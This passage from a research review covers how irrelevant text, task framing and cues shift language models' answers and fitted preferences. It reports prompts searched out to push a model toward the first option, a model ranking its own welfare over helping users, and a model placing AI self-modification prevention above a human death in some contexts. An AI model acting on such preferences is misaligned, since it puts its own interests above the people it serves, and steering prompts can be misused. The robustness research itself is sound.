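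Later models made the same mistake. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a test of 2024 models in which one such sentence cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) compared different kinds of added sentence. The table gives the accuracy of two models that reasoned step by step.

| Added sentence | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
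|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| A description without numbers | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| A description with numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| A plausible distractor with the same numbers | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Descriptions without numbers made almost no difference. The plausible distractors did the most harm, but Qu and Gomes had picked them for that purpose. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractors for each type of problem, and Qu and Gomes chose one that could pass as relevant.

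They also looked for the cause inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. For problems that the model solved with a harmless description but failed with a distractor, they copied its internal state for the question from the harmless prompt into the distractor prompt. Copying at any of the first 22 layers fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments suggest that these early layers determine which operations the model performs, so the distractor seems to disrupt the choice of operations rather than the arithmetic. This looks more like a misjudgement of relevance than general instability. School problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so trying to use every number is somewhat reasonable.

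Models trained to reason at length are less affected by distractors, but their accuracy still drops. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used arithmetic problems in Bangla, it dropped by 14 to 20 percentage points.

### Invented words before exam questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' answers change when random letters, which are clearly not part of the question, come before it. They invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters each and strung them together into ten passages of about 10,000 tokens each. They put these passages before questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions) and two open-ended ones (Humanity's Last Exam, which is very hard, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts). Eight models answered each question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, with each passage used twice. The researchers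 turned reasoning off, or set it to its lowest level in the two models where it can't be turned off.

Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without a passage, and sᵢⱼ the probability with passage j. The change on question i is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ₁₀)/10 − sᵢ₀

The average of Δᵢ over all N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures:

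Average absolute change = ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N| ) / N

Worst-tail loss = −(average of Δᵢ over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

An invented test of ten questions shows why accuracy alone can mislead.

| Question | Correct without a passage | Correct with a passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
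| 9 and 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Accuracy is 68% in both conditions because the loss on question 1 equals the combined gains on questions 2 and 3. The average absolute change is 10 points. The worst-tail loss is 50 points because question 1 alone makes up the worst tenth of the questions.

Both measures may still understate the effect of any one passage. Each Δᵢ averages over ten passages, so if one passage helps on a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel before the calculation takes the absolute value.

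The next table gives the results for GPQA in percentage points, after the bootstrap correction for noise.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Average absolute change | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
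| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, although its average absolute change reached 4.9 points on GPQA. The highest figures on any benchmark, 13.6 and 53.2, also come from GPQA, and belong to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Mistral Large 3. Gemini mostly improved, so its overall accuracy rose noticeably, while Mistral had severe losses on a few questions. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of the questions together accounted for 88% of the total absolute change.

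Some of these figures are rough. An average absolute change can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b's is 1.2 and its accuracy fell by 2.1, which suggests that the noise correction removed too much. GPQA supplied only 190 questions, so the worst tenth contains only 19. When Zhang and colleagues used half of the runs to pick Mistral's worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, they got 61.7 points. The 95% interval runs from 40 to 75, so the loss is very large even at the low end.

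For example, GPT-5.4 got one question right only when the prompt included an irrelevant passage, and another only when it didn't. The first asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw that costs $13 to make, plus $10 in overheads. Without the passage, GPT-5.4 wrongly added the overheads and answered $23, but with it, the model correctly answered $13. The second question asks for 22/2 + 9. GPT-5.4 first chose 19, which is wrong, in both conditions. Without the passage, it corrected this to 20 while explaining its choice, but with the passage, it added 11 and 9 to get 19.

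### What predicts a change

The changes are specific to each model but not random. Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs into two halves and compared the changes question by question. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model, so mostly the same questions changed in both.

An irrelevant passage tends to change a model's answers more on questions where the model was already uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of correct answers without a passage. This is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change in log-odds was 0.66 when the same runs were used to measure both. But chance errors in those runs affect both measurements, which can inflate the correlation. With separate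 runs it fell to 0.21, about half of the highest value that such noisy measurements would allow.

The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was modest, at 0.21. It was the same on the probability and log-odds scales, so it doesn't arise only because probabilities have more room to change when the model is uncertain. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the answers got better or worse.

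Three language models judged whether each question had more than one reasonable interpretation or lacked necessary information. The number of models that flagged a question had almost no correlation with the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes. Language models may miss some ambiguity, but this result doesn't support the idea that badly written questions cause the instability.

Knowing which questions one model changed on was also little help in predicting which ones another would change on. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise could not have hidden a strong relationship, because a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22. Two models' lists of the 50 questions with the largest losses typically had about eight questions in common, compared with five expected by chance. Reordering the answer options, by contrast, tends to affect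 many of the same questions in different models.

However, these comparisons take the direction of a change into account. If a passage helped one model and hurt another on the same question, the correlation would miss that it affected both. The study therefore shows that one model's gains and losses don't predict another's, but it doesn't rule out that some questions are unstable across models.

Further training of the same model can also change which questions are unstable. On MMLU, the changes on each question in Gemma 4 12B before its chat training had a correlation of 0.01 with the changes after it. The worst-tail loss rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points, although accuracy rose by 20 points. Qwen3.5-9B's worst-tail loss also rose after chat training, from 13.7 to 21.3 points. The experimenters could read these smaller models' probabilities directly, so sampling noise can't explain the increases.

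### Other kinds of text, and longer text

Invented words are rare in real prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which GPT-5.4 had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three changed GPT-5.4's answers. The earlier questions and answers produced the largest average absolute change, probably because they look most like the task. Invented words caused the largest worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA. The changes from different kinds of text correlated at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so a question whose answer changes with one kind of text is somewhat more likely to change with another.

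The average is not always as steady as it was with invented words. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 benchmarks, adding to the prompt a random document, a random chat history, or text that a language model had written to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA fell from 84% to 72% with either kind of random text. Across all the benchmarks, misleading text usually lowered accuracy more than random text did.

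Their most striking figure, a drop of about 80%, is based on harmonic means, which give great weight to the lowest score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 10.2% on one test of tool use without added text and 0.8% with misleading text, and this one score largely determines the result. An ordinary average of the model's 11 scores falls from 48% to 27%, a drop of 45%. That is still large, but the model is small and the text was designed to mislead.

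Passages of just ten tokens, or roughly three invented words, measurably changed some answers from both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Longer passages generally had larger effects, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail loss stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000. Length also affected which questions' answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes from 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those from 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those from 10,000. Testing a short passage is therefore a poor way to predict how a long one will affect the answer to a particular question.

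### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering removed much of the instability that invented words caused. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures and increased its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81% to 88%. Going from medium to high did not further reduce the worst-tail loss in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made hardly any calculation errors, but it still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied a wrong rule.

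Asking GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, its average absolute change fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, the worst-tail loss fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6. Working through a problem can help a model catch a calculation error, but it can't supply a fact the model fails to recall.

Lee and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which accuracy fell as models spent more tokens reasoning on noisy prompts. The type of text may explain the difference. A model can build a document or a misleading hint into its argument, but random letters contain nothing to reason about. Harder questions also tend to get longer reasoning, so this correlation doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the errors.

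### Irrelevant prompts found by search

Zhang and colleagues drew their passages at random, so their results describe what a typical meaningless text does. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that have a strong effect. A language model wrote 24 instructions about such things as tone, persona or ritual, and a filter rejected any that used words from the task, such as "number" and "calculate" for arithmetic problems. The experimenters tested each instruction on sample questions, kept the best five, and had the language model write 24 variations on them. They did this three times, used a second set of questions to choose the best instruction, and measured accuracy with that instruction on a third set.

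The table compares the winners with two alternatives, averaged over seven benchmarks. The standard prompts give general advice, such as "think step by step", and the table reports the one with the best average score.

| Model | Best standard prompt | Prompt optimised for the task | Irrelevant prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
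| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best standard prompt in the two smallest models and much better in the other two. The final questions were new, so the gains are not just luck in the search. But the search picked the best of 96 candidates, so the gains don't show what an ordinary irrelevant prompt would do. Suppose irrelevant prompts have no effect on average, and their individual effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 96 would gain about 7.5 points, even if the rounds of variation added nothing.

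The subject of the prompt may also matter less than the answer format it specifies. In another search, Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts made of gibberish, with only enough English to say how to present the answer. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with gibberish and 54% with a readable irrelevant prompt. On school arithmetic, the same model scored 92% with the irrelevant prompt but only 47% to 83% with the standard prompts, which is surprisingly low for a model of its size. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

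The prompts generally worked only for the model and benchmark used in the search. OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of a set of arithmetic problems with the prompt selected for those problems, but 14% with the one selected for medical questions. Prompts found for OLMo also did poorly in other models. However, when Batorski and colleagues searched across all seven benchmarks at once, they found a single prompt for Qwen3.5-27B that averaged 73%, so one prompt can work across several benchmarks in the same model.

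They also searched for prompts that made models choose the first option. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B chose it 99.7% of the time with the best prompts, compared with 92% when told outright to pick the first answer. But these prompts drew on the theme of coming first, which is not really irrelevant to choosing the first option. With gibberish, the figure was only 57%. These results are better evidence that a model can follow an indirect hint than that meaningless text can control its choice.

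An attacker can get effects like these, and so can a developer who tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the best. A user who happens to paste an unrelated page before a question is much closer to the random case.

### What correct answers can show about preferences

Most of these experiments record whether an answer is correct, which is not the same as measuring the relative preference between two options. In this example, A is correct:

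| | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 |
| First text | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 2 |
| Second text | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 |

The first text lowers accuracy by 15 points without affecting the preference between A and B. The second triples the odds of A over B, but a study of accuracy would not detect this. Both effects can easily occur in MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, while open-ended questions have no set of options.

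Many of the errors also come from steps that a preference need not involve, such as calculation. A language model classified GPT-5.4's large changes, and it labelled 62% of the errors that the passages introduced on MMLU-Pro as calculation mistakes and 96% of those on SimpleQA as false facts. A choice between two paint colours requires no calculation that could go wrong, which might make it steadier, but it also has no correct answer to keep the model's choice from changing.

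The link with uncertainty is the finding most likely to carry over from accuracy to preferences. Order effects are also largest when two options are nearly tied, so irrelevant text should mainly change weak preferences. An experimenter could test this by replacing the probability of a correct answer in the formula for Δᵢ with the log-odds of A over B. Preferences may also be less stable than accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 12 points on GPQA but by 31 points on questions about its survival instinct.

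## Do a model's rankings hold when the surrounding task changes?

A model's preferences might stay the same when a page of irrelevant text is added to the prompt, but change when the choice is part of a task, such as writing a news article. To test this, researchers ask a model to compare many pairs of outcomes, turn its choices into a ranking, and repeat the process with a different prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for stability. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

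### How pairwise choices become utilities

In each prompt, Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they showed the options in both orders.

They then gave each outcome a fitted utility, using a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. The method treats the utility of an outcome x as a number that varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). If the variations are normal and independent, and the model always takes the outcome with the higher utility at that moment, then

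P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A program searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the recorded choices.

Suppose every σ is 1, and a model chooses x over y 76% of the time and y over z 76% of the time. Each gap in μ must then be 1, so x is 2 above z, and the formula predicts the model will choose x over z 92% of the time. (The Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses, would predict 91%.) If the model actually chose x over z only 60% of the time, no set of utilities could reproduce all three results. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices follow a consistent order. It doesn't show what the model would choose from a longer list, because every prompt offers only two options.

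Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to test, so the program uses earlier results to choose which pairs to test next. After a random start, it picks pairs whose fitted utilities are close, because the winner is harder to predict, and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a similar method with every σ fixed at 1 and ranked 500 items with 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the number of possible pairs.

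Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When a model picked the same letter in both orders, averaging gave each outcome 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, but Yin and colleagues' colour experiments showed that a model can still slightly prefer one outcome in such pairs.

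### The evidence for stability

Mazeika and colleagues changed the prompt in five ways and refitted the utilities each time. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and added typos, reworded the question ("Which of these choices would you select?"), and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. For the fifth change, they put the question after a software log containing a bug report, some code and the model's own attempt at a fix. One question was whether the model would rather save a child from a terminal illness or save OpenAI's model weights from deletion.

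They ran these checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In both models, the utilities from different versions of the prompt correlated strongly with one another, and far more strongly than with random utilities. The rankings therefore don't depend on one particular wording or pair of labels. Changing the temperature also made little difference, with correlations above 0.99.

The correlation between fitted utilities can be high even when preferences have changed. If an edit halved every utility, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the 76% preference in the example would fall to 64%. The correlation can also stay high when similar outcomes shift relative to each other, because large differences remain, such as an asteroid impact ranking far below a kayak in any version of the prompt. Accuracy hid changes in the same way when invented words came before exam questions.

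Mazeika and colleagues also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as they revealed the software log in ten steps. For GPT-4o-mini, they report trends between −0.06 and 0.07 and call the drift minimal. If those figures are per step, the largest trend adds up to a change of about 0.6 over the whole log. With every σ at 1, a change of that size would raise the probability that the model chooses an outcome from one half to about two thirds, so the utilities of some outcomes may have shifted noticeably.

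### The same choices inside a writing task

People more often ask a model to choose something in the course of a task than after unrelated text such as a software log. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to make the same choices as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all. A line at the top of the prompt named the task, and a line after the options contained an instruction to reason within that task before choosing. The model had up to 768 tokens for this reasoning. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

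In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 15 countries (105 pairs) and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and two were more factual, about democracy and life expectancy. For each question, they tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. They also reworded the prompts and varied the temperature for one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

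| What changed (Llama-3.3-70B) | Significant tests | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| The wording | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

The last column assumes the usual 5% threshold. Temperature had no detectable effect, and rewording had little, if any. The 60 tests of the task aren't independent, because they reuse the same five sets of answers, but chance is unlikely to explain 22 significant results. Across all five models, 37% of such tests were significant.

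The changes also went in the same direction for all five models. Relative to its own average, each model ranked countries of the Global North higher when there was no task and countries of the Global South higher when it was writing a video script. Random variation would be unlikely to produce this agreement.

In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in six groups: human lives, money, animals, powers for AI systems, world events, and the model's own fate. They tested each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context. The table shows how many outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and how far outcomes moved on average between two contexts.

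| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Average move (places out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.5 |

Yet the rankings from different contexts had an average rank correlation of 0.96.

### How both results can be true

The rank correlation between two rankings of n outcomes is

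ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where d is the number of places that an outcome moves. If all 50 outcomes swapped places with a neighbour, every rank would change, but ρ would still be 0.998. A correlation of 0.96 allows a root-mean-square move of about four places. So there is no conflict between a correlation of 0.96 and changes in rank for 60.8% of the outcomes.

The correlation is also high partly because the list includes extremes. A model will rank nuclear war near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's near the top whatever it is writing. The outcomes about human lives differ mainly in the region where somebody is saved, and these are the comparisons people worry about when they ask whether a model values some lives above others. Among these outcomes alone, the average correlation was 0.88. For the two contexts whose rankings differed most, it averaged 0.71, and in Qwen3-30B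 it was 0.42.

A small shift in ranking can reverse the order of two outcomes that are close together. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only one of these contexts could therefore have found or missed a worrying preference, depending on the context.

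The two studies also changed different things. In their software check, Mazeika and colleagues asked the model an unrelated question after it had finished the task. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, the choice was part of what the model had to write. A ranking can stay the same when irrelevant material is added and still change when the choice serves a different purpose. The studies also used different models, and Trhlik and colleagues let theirs reason before answering. This difference in format probably does not explain why the results differ, because Trhlik and colleagues' main patterns also appeared when the models answered with a single letter.

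Trhlik and colleagues tested rewording only on the country questions, so their results alone can't show that the task affects fitted utilities more than the wording does. That conclusion depends on combining their results with the earlier checks, which used other models and a longer list of outcomes.

### How large are the changes?

A change in a model's rankings can be statistically significant without being large. Outcomes moved about as far in Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings (2.6 places) as in Llama-3.1-8B's (2.7). Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most sensitive to context and Llama as the least because 33% of the tests on Claude's rankings were significant, compared with 12% for Llama. Claude's choices were probably more consistent within each context, which makes a move of the same size easier to detect.

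To estimate roughly how such moves affect choices, suppose the 50 utilities are evenly spread from −3 to 3 and every σ is 1. An option that rises 2.5 places then gains 0.31 in utility, which raises its chance of beating a previously equal rival from 50% to 59%, enough to reverse close choices. Real utilities are not evenly spread, so some moves of this size will matter more and others less.

Trhlik and colleagues' most striking figure is that exchange rates between outcomes varied 2.47-fold. The idea of an exchange rate comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked how many units of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

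U(N units of X) = a(X) × ln N + b(X)

Two quantities have equal value when their utilities match. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Small differences in utility produce large differences in these rates. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 between their values of b produces a rate of ten to one, and reducing the gap by 0.35 would halve the rate.

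Trhlik and colleagues calculated something different, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, ignoring minus signs. But pairwise choices determine only the gaps between utilities. Adding the same number to every μ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a ratio has no meaning until somebody decides which outcome has a utility of zero. Trhlik and colleagues gave that role to "no change" in every context. This invented example shows what can go wrong:

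| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Reddit post | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 |

In the Reddit post, "no change" has become slightly more attractive relative to both A and B. The model is exactly as likely to choose A over B as before, but the exchange rate has nearly doubled. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem because they calculate rates by finding quantities of equal value, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change which quantities are equal.

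The ratio also becomes erratic when its denominator is close to zero. If B's utility fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and A's stayed at 0.9, the ratio would double again, from 9 to 18. For one pair of outcomes in twenty, the largest exchange rate was at least 38 times the smallest, averaged over the models. Small denominators probably explain many of these extreme cases, since the outcomes included gaining or owing a single dollar, which a model might well value about the same as no change.

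Trhlik and colleagues checked this by recalculating the rates with $1 million or $100 million as the denominator. The median variation was then about 1.9-fold for human lives and about 2-fold over all groups. So very small denominators don't account for the whole effect, though these figures depend on where "no change" falls on the utility scale. Trhlik and colleagues also describe the result as a near doubling of a life's value in money. That is correct only if utility rises in proportion to money. On a logarithmic curve like the one Mazeika and colleagues use, something with twice the utility of $1 million could be worth far more than $2 million.

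The 2.47 is also the ratio between the highest and lowest of five contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was 1.55-fold. With five contexts, the highest-to-lowest ratio will always be roughly the square of the typical difference, and adding more contexts would increase it even if the new ones were no more unusual than the first five. A better measure of relative preference would be the shift in log-odds for each pair of outcomes, which doesn't require a zero point. Trhlik and colleagues have released all the choices, so anyone can calculate it.

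### A different preference or a different job?

A model writing a Reddit post may choose the country that would make the better post, while the video script requires it to write in the user's voice. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Some of these changes may not indicate instability, since a new goal is a good reason to answer differently.

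This explanation fits well with how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the money outcomes when writing for Reddit. Its ranking changed more there than in any other context, because being in debt moved up. Owing $100 million makes a good story, and it is hard to see why writing for Reddit would make Claude like debt more.

Other results fit it less well. Claude's choices about life expectancy differed significantly in 6 of the 10 pairs of contexts, although the facts are the same in a school essay and a news article. But these differences may be small ones that were easy to detect because Claude's factual choices were almost unanimous. Averaged over the models, the gap in rank between the Global North and South moved by 0.4 places on the factual questions and 1.9 places on matters of taste.

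An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting the model finish the article and then asking for its own preference. If the ranking returned to what it was without a task, the task had only changed what the model was trying to do. The experimenter could also ask which outcome the reader would favour and compare the two rankings.

The ranking a model gives without a task isn't necessarily its true one, though. Trhlik and colleagues found that the models wrote in a formal, essay-like style when they had no task, and that only one of the five contexts, the Reddit post, produced a more unusual ranking of outcomes than having no task did. A bare question is also a context, and models may have learned to answer it in a particular way.

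It also helps to include a question that ought to change the ranking. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' film preferences using four wordings, with 4,000 comparisons for each. Three asked for the model's evaluation in different words. The fourth asked which film would suit an audience, which the experimenters expected to produce a different ranking. If it produced the same ranking as the others, agreement among the first three would be poor evidence of a stable preference, because the model might give that ranking in response to almost any question about films.

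### Shopping for pleasure or for practical use

In shopping tasks, it is easier to tell when a changed choice is sensible. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, 12 models chose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. A neutral prompt said only that the user needed the product. Other prompts added a cue that suggested pleasure, such as curiosity about better versions, or practical use, such as replacing a worn-out item without overpaying.

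On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often with a pleasure cue as with a practical one. Much of this is reasonable, because a user who wants to avoid overpaying has told the model what matters, and a good assistant should respond. The cue about the source of the money is a stricter test. The user pays with either a gift card or a current account and keeps any money left over in both cases, so the better buy should be the same. The gift card still raised premium choices by 36%. That is much less than the 248% rise from the treat cue, but it is the hardest of the five effects to justify.

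Without a cue, the models' choices were much closer to those with a pleasure cue than to those with a practical one, so the neutral prompt was again not a midpoint. Most of the difference between the two cues therefore came from practical cues moving the models away from premium products, which they tended to choose by default.

If a cue works by changing what the buyer cares about, it should change how the model weighs quality against price. The study represents the value of a product with quality q and price p as

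value = α(Q) × q − α(P) × p

Thoughts of pleasure lead people to give more weight to quality relative to price. The experimenters slightly varied prices and descriptions and measured how ten models' choices changed under each cue.

| Effect of a pleasure cue on the two weights | Share of model–cue combinations | If the directions were random |
|---|---|---|
| Both change as in people | 26% | 25% |
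| Only one changes as in people | 62% | 50% |
| Neither does | 12% | 25% |

The models responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price made them choose it 15 percentage points less often, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often. But the full human pattern appeared about as often as it would by chance. So the cues changed which product the models chose, but mostly not by making them give more weight to quality and less to price. A model may simply associate treats with premium products.

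The cues had the most effect when the choice was close under a neutral prompt, which is also when order and irrelevant text have the most effect. Larger models were not reliably more stable, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the cues' effect larger.

### Tests by a developer

At least one developer now tests the stability of its models' preferences before release. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its published report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes giving the model pairs from a set of 3,600 tasks and asking it to complete the one it preferred. The company then ranked the tasks with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

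It repeated the test with other wordings. One was more casual and did not require the model to do the task, one said that other agents would complete the leftover tasks, and others asked for the most enjoyable or most engaging task. The correlations between these rankings were 0.73 to 0.89. When the prompt asked which task was most helpful, which is a different question, the correlation with the ranking of preferred tasks was only 0.48. The lower figure is a good sign that the model didn't just give the same ranking to every question.

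A correlation of 0.73 still leaves considerable disagreement. Some of it must be noise, because each rating comes from about 50 comparisons. Repeating the test with the standard wording would show how much. On the other hand, the set included harmful tasks, which came last for every model tested. If they come last under any wording, including them raises all the correlations, just as including nuclear war does in a list of outcomes.

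Anthropic also asked models to choose between two situations. In one, the company makes a change that the model had suggested for its own welfare. In the other, the model helps in a minor way, such as by saving a user several hours. The table shows how often three models chose the welfare change.

| Framing | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59% | 47% | 40% |
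| "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team" | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| A note that training may make models undervalue their welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

(One sentence in the card swaps the 83% and the 91%, but the order here matches the rest of the card and the other models' results.) Between the plain question and the note about training, the odds of choosing welfare rose about sevenfold for Mythos Preview, tenfold for Opus 4.6 and twofold for Sonnet 4.6.

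Rewording had a much smaller effect. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, with different wordings and orders, and only 8% of Mythos Preview's answers differed from its most common answer to the same question. Trhlik and colleagues also found that choices change much less with the wording than with the situation. The cause is again uncertain, because a model told that the welfare team is asking may express a preference more freely, or it may give the answer that the team seems to want.

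Some priorities were still clear. When the welfare team was mentioned, Mythos Preview chose its own welfare over preventing a minor harm, such as an insult to a user, only 12% of the time.

The card also includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which compared Mythos Preview's stated preferences with its choices. The stated preferences were largely consistent with one another, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones the model would choose to perform. It stated a preference for creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. In Anthropic's own test, the model did tend to choose more difficult tasks, so this finding may also depend on how the experimenter sets up the choice.

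Eleos also found that Mythos Preview wrote upbeat corporate text without protest when instructed to, but declined many such requests when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. An ordinary request would not have revealed this preference, because the user's wishes outweighed it.

Anthropic has continued these assessments. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on a later model's card, has sections on task preferences and trade-offs. Another commentary, *fable and mythos model welfare*, reports that the assessment of Claude Mythos 5 followed similar procedures to the earlier ones, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted.

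### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a fitted utility measures something like a desire, a model might do better work when a preferred outcome depends on that work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model won. Judges who couldn't see the outcome compared pairs of texts.

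| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes had at most a small effect. The other results show that the models could write better or worse, that the judges could tell, and that what the sponsor would fund could make a difference.

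The experiment is less decisive about whether the preferences are real. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both alternatives saved lives, and a person who preferred to save one group might try equally hard to save either. The fourth group, political policies, is a better test of motivation. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Where preferences predicted what models did, the models were still choosing or recommending something, which is much closer to the original test than writing a better essay is.

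## What makes choices steadier, and at what cost?

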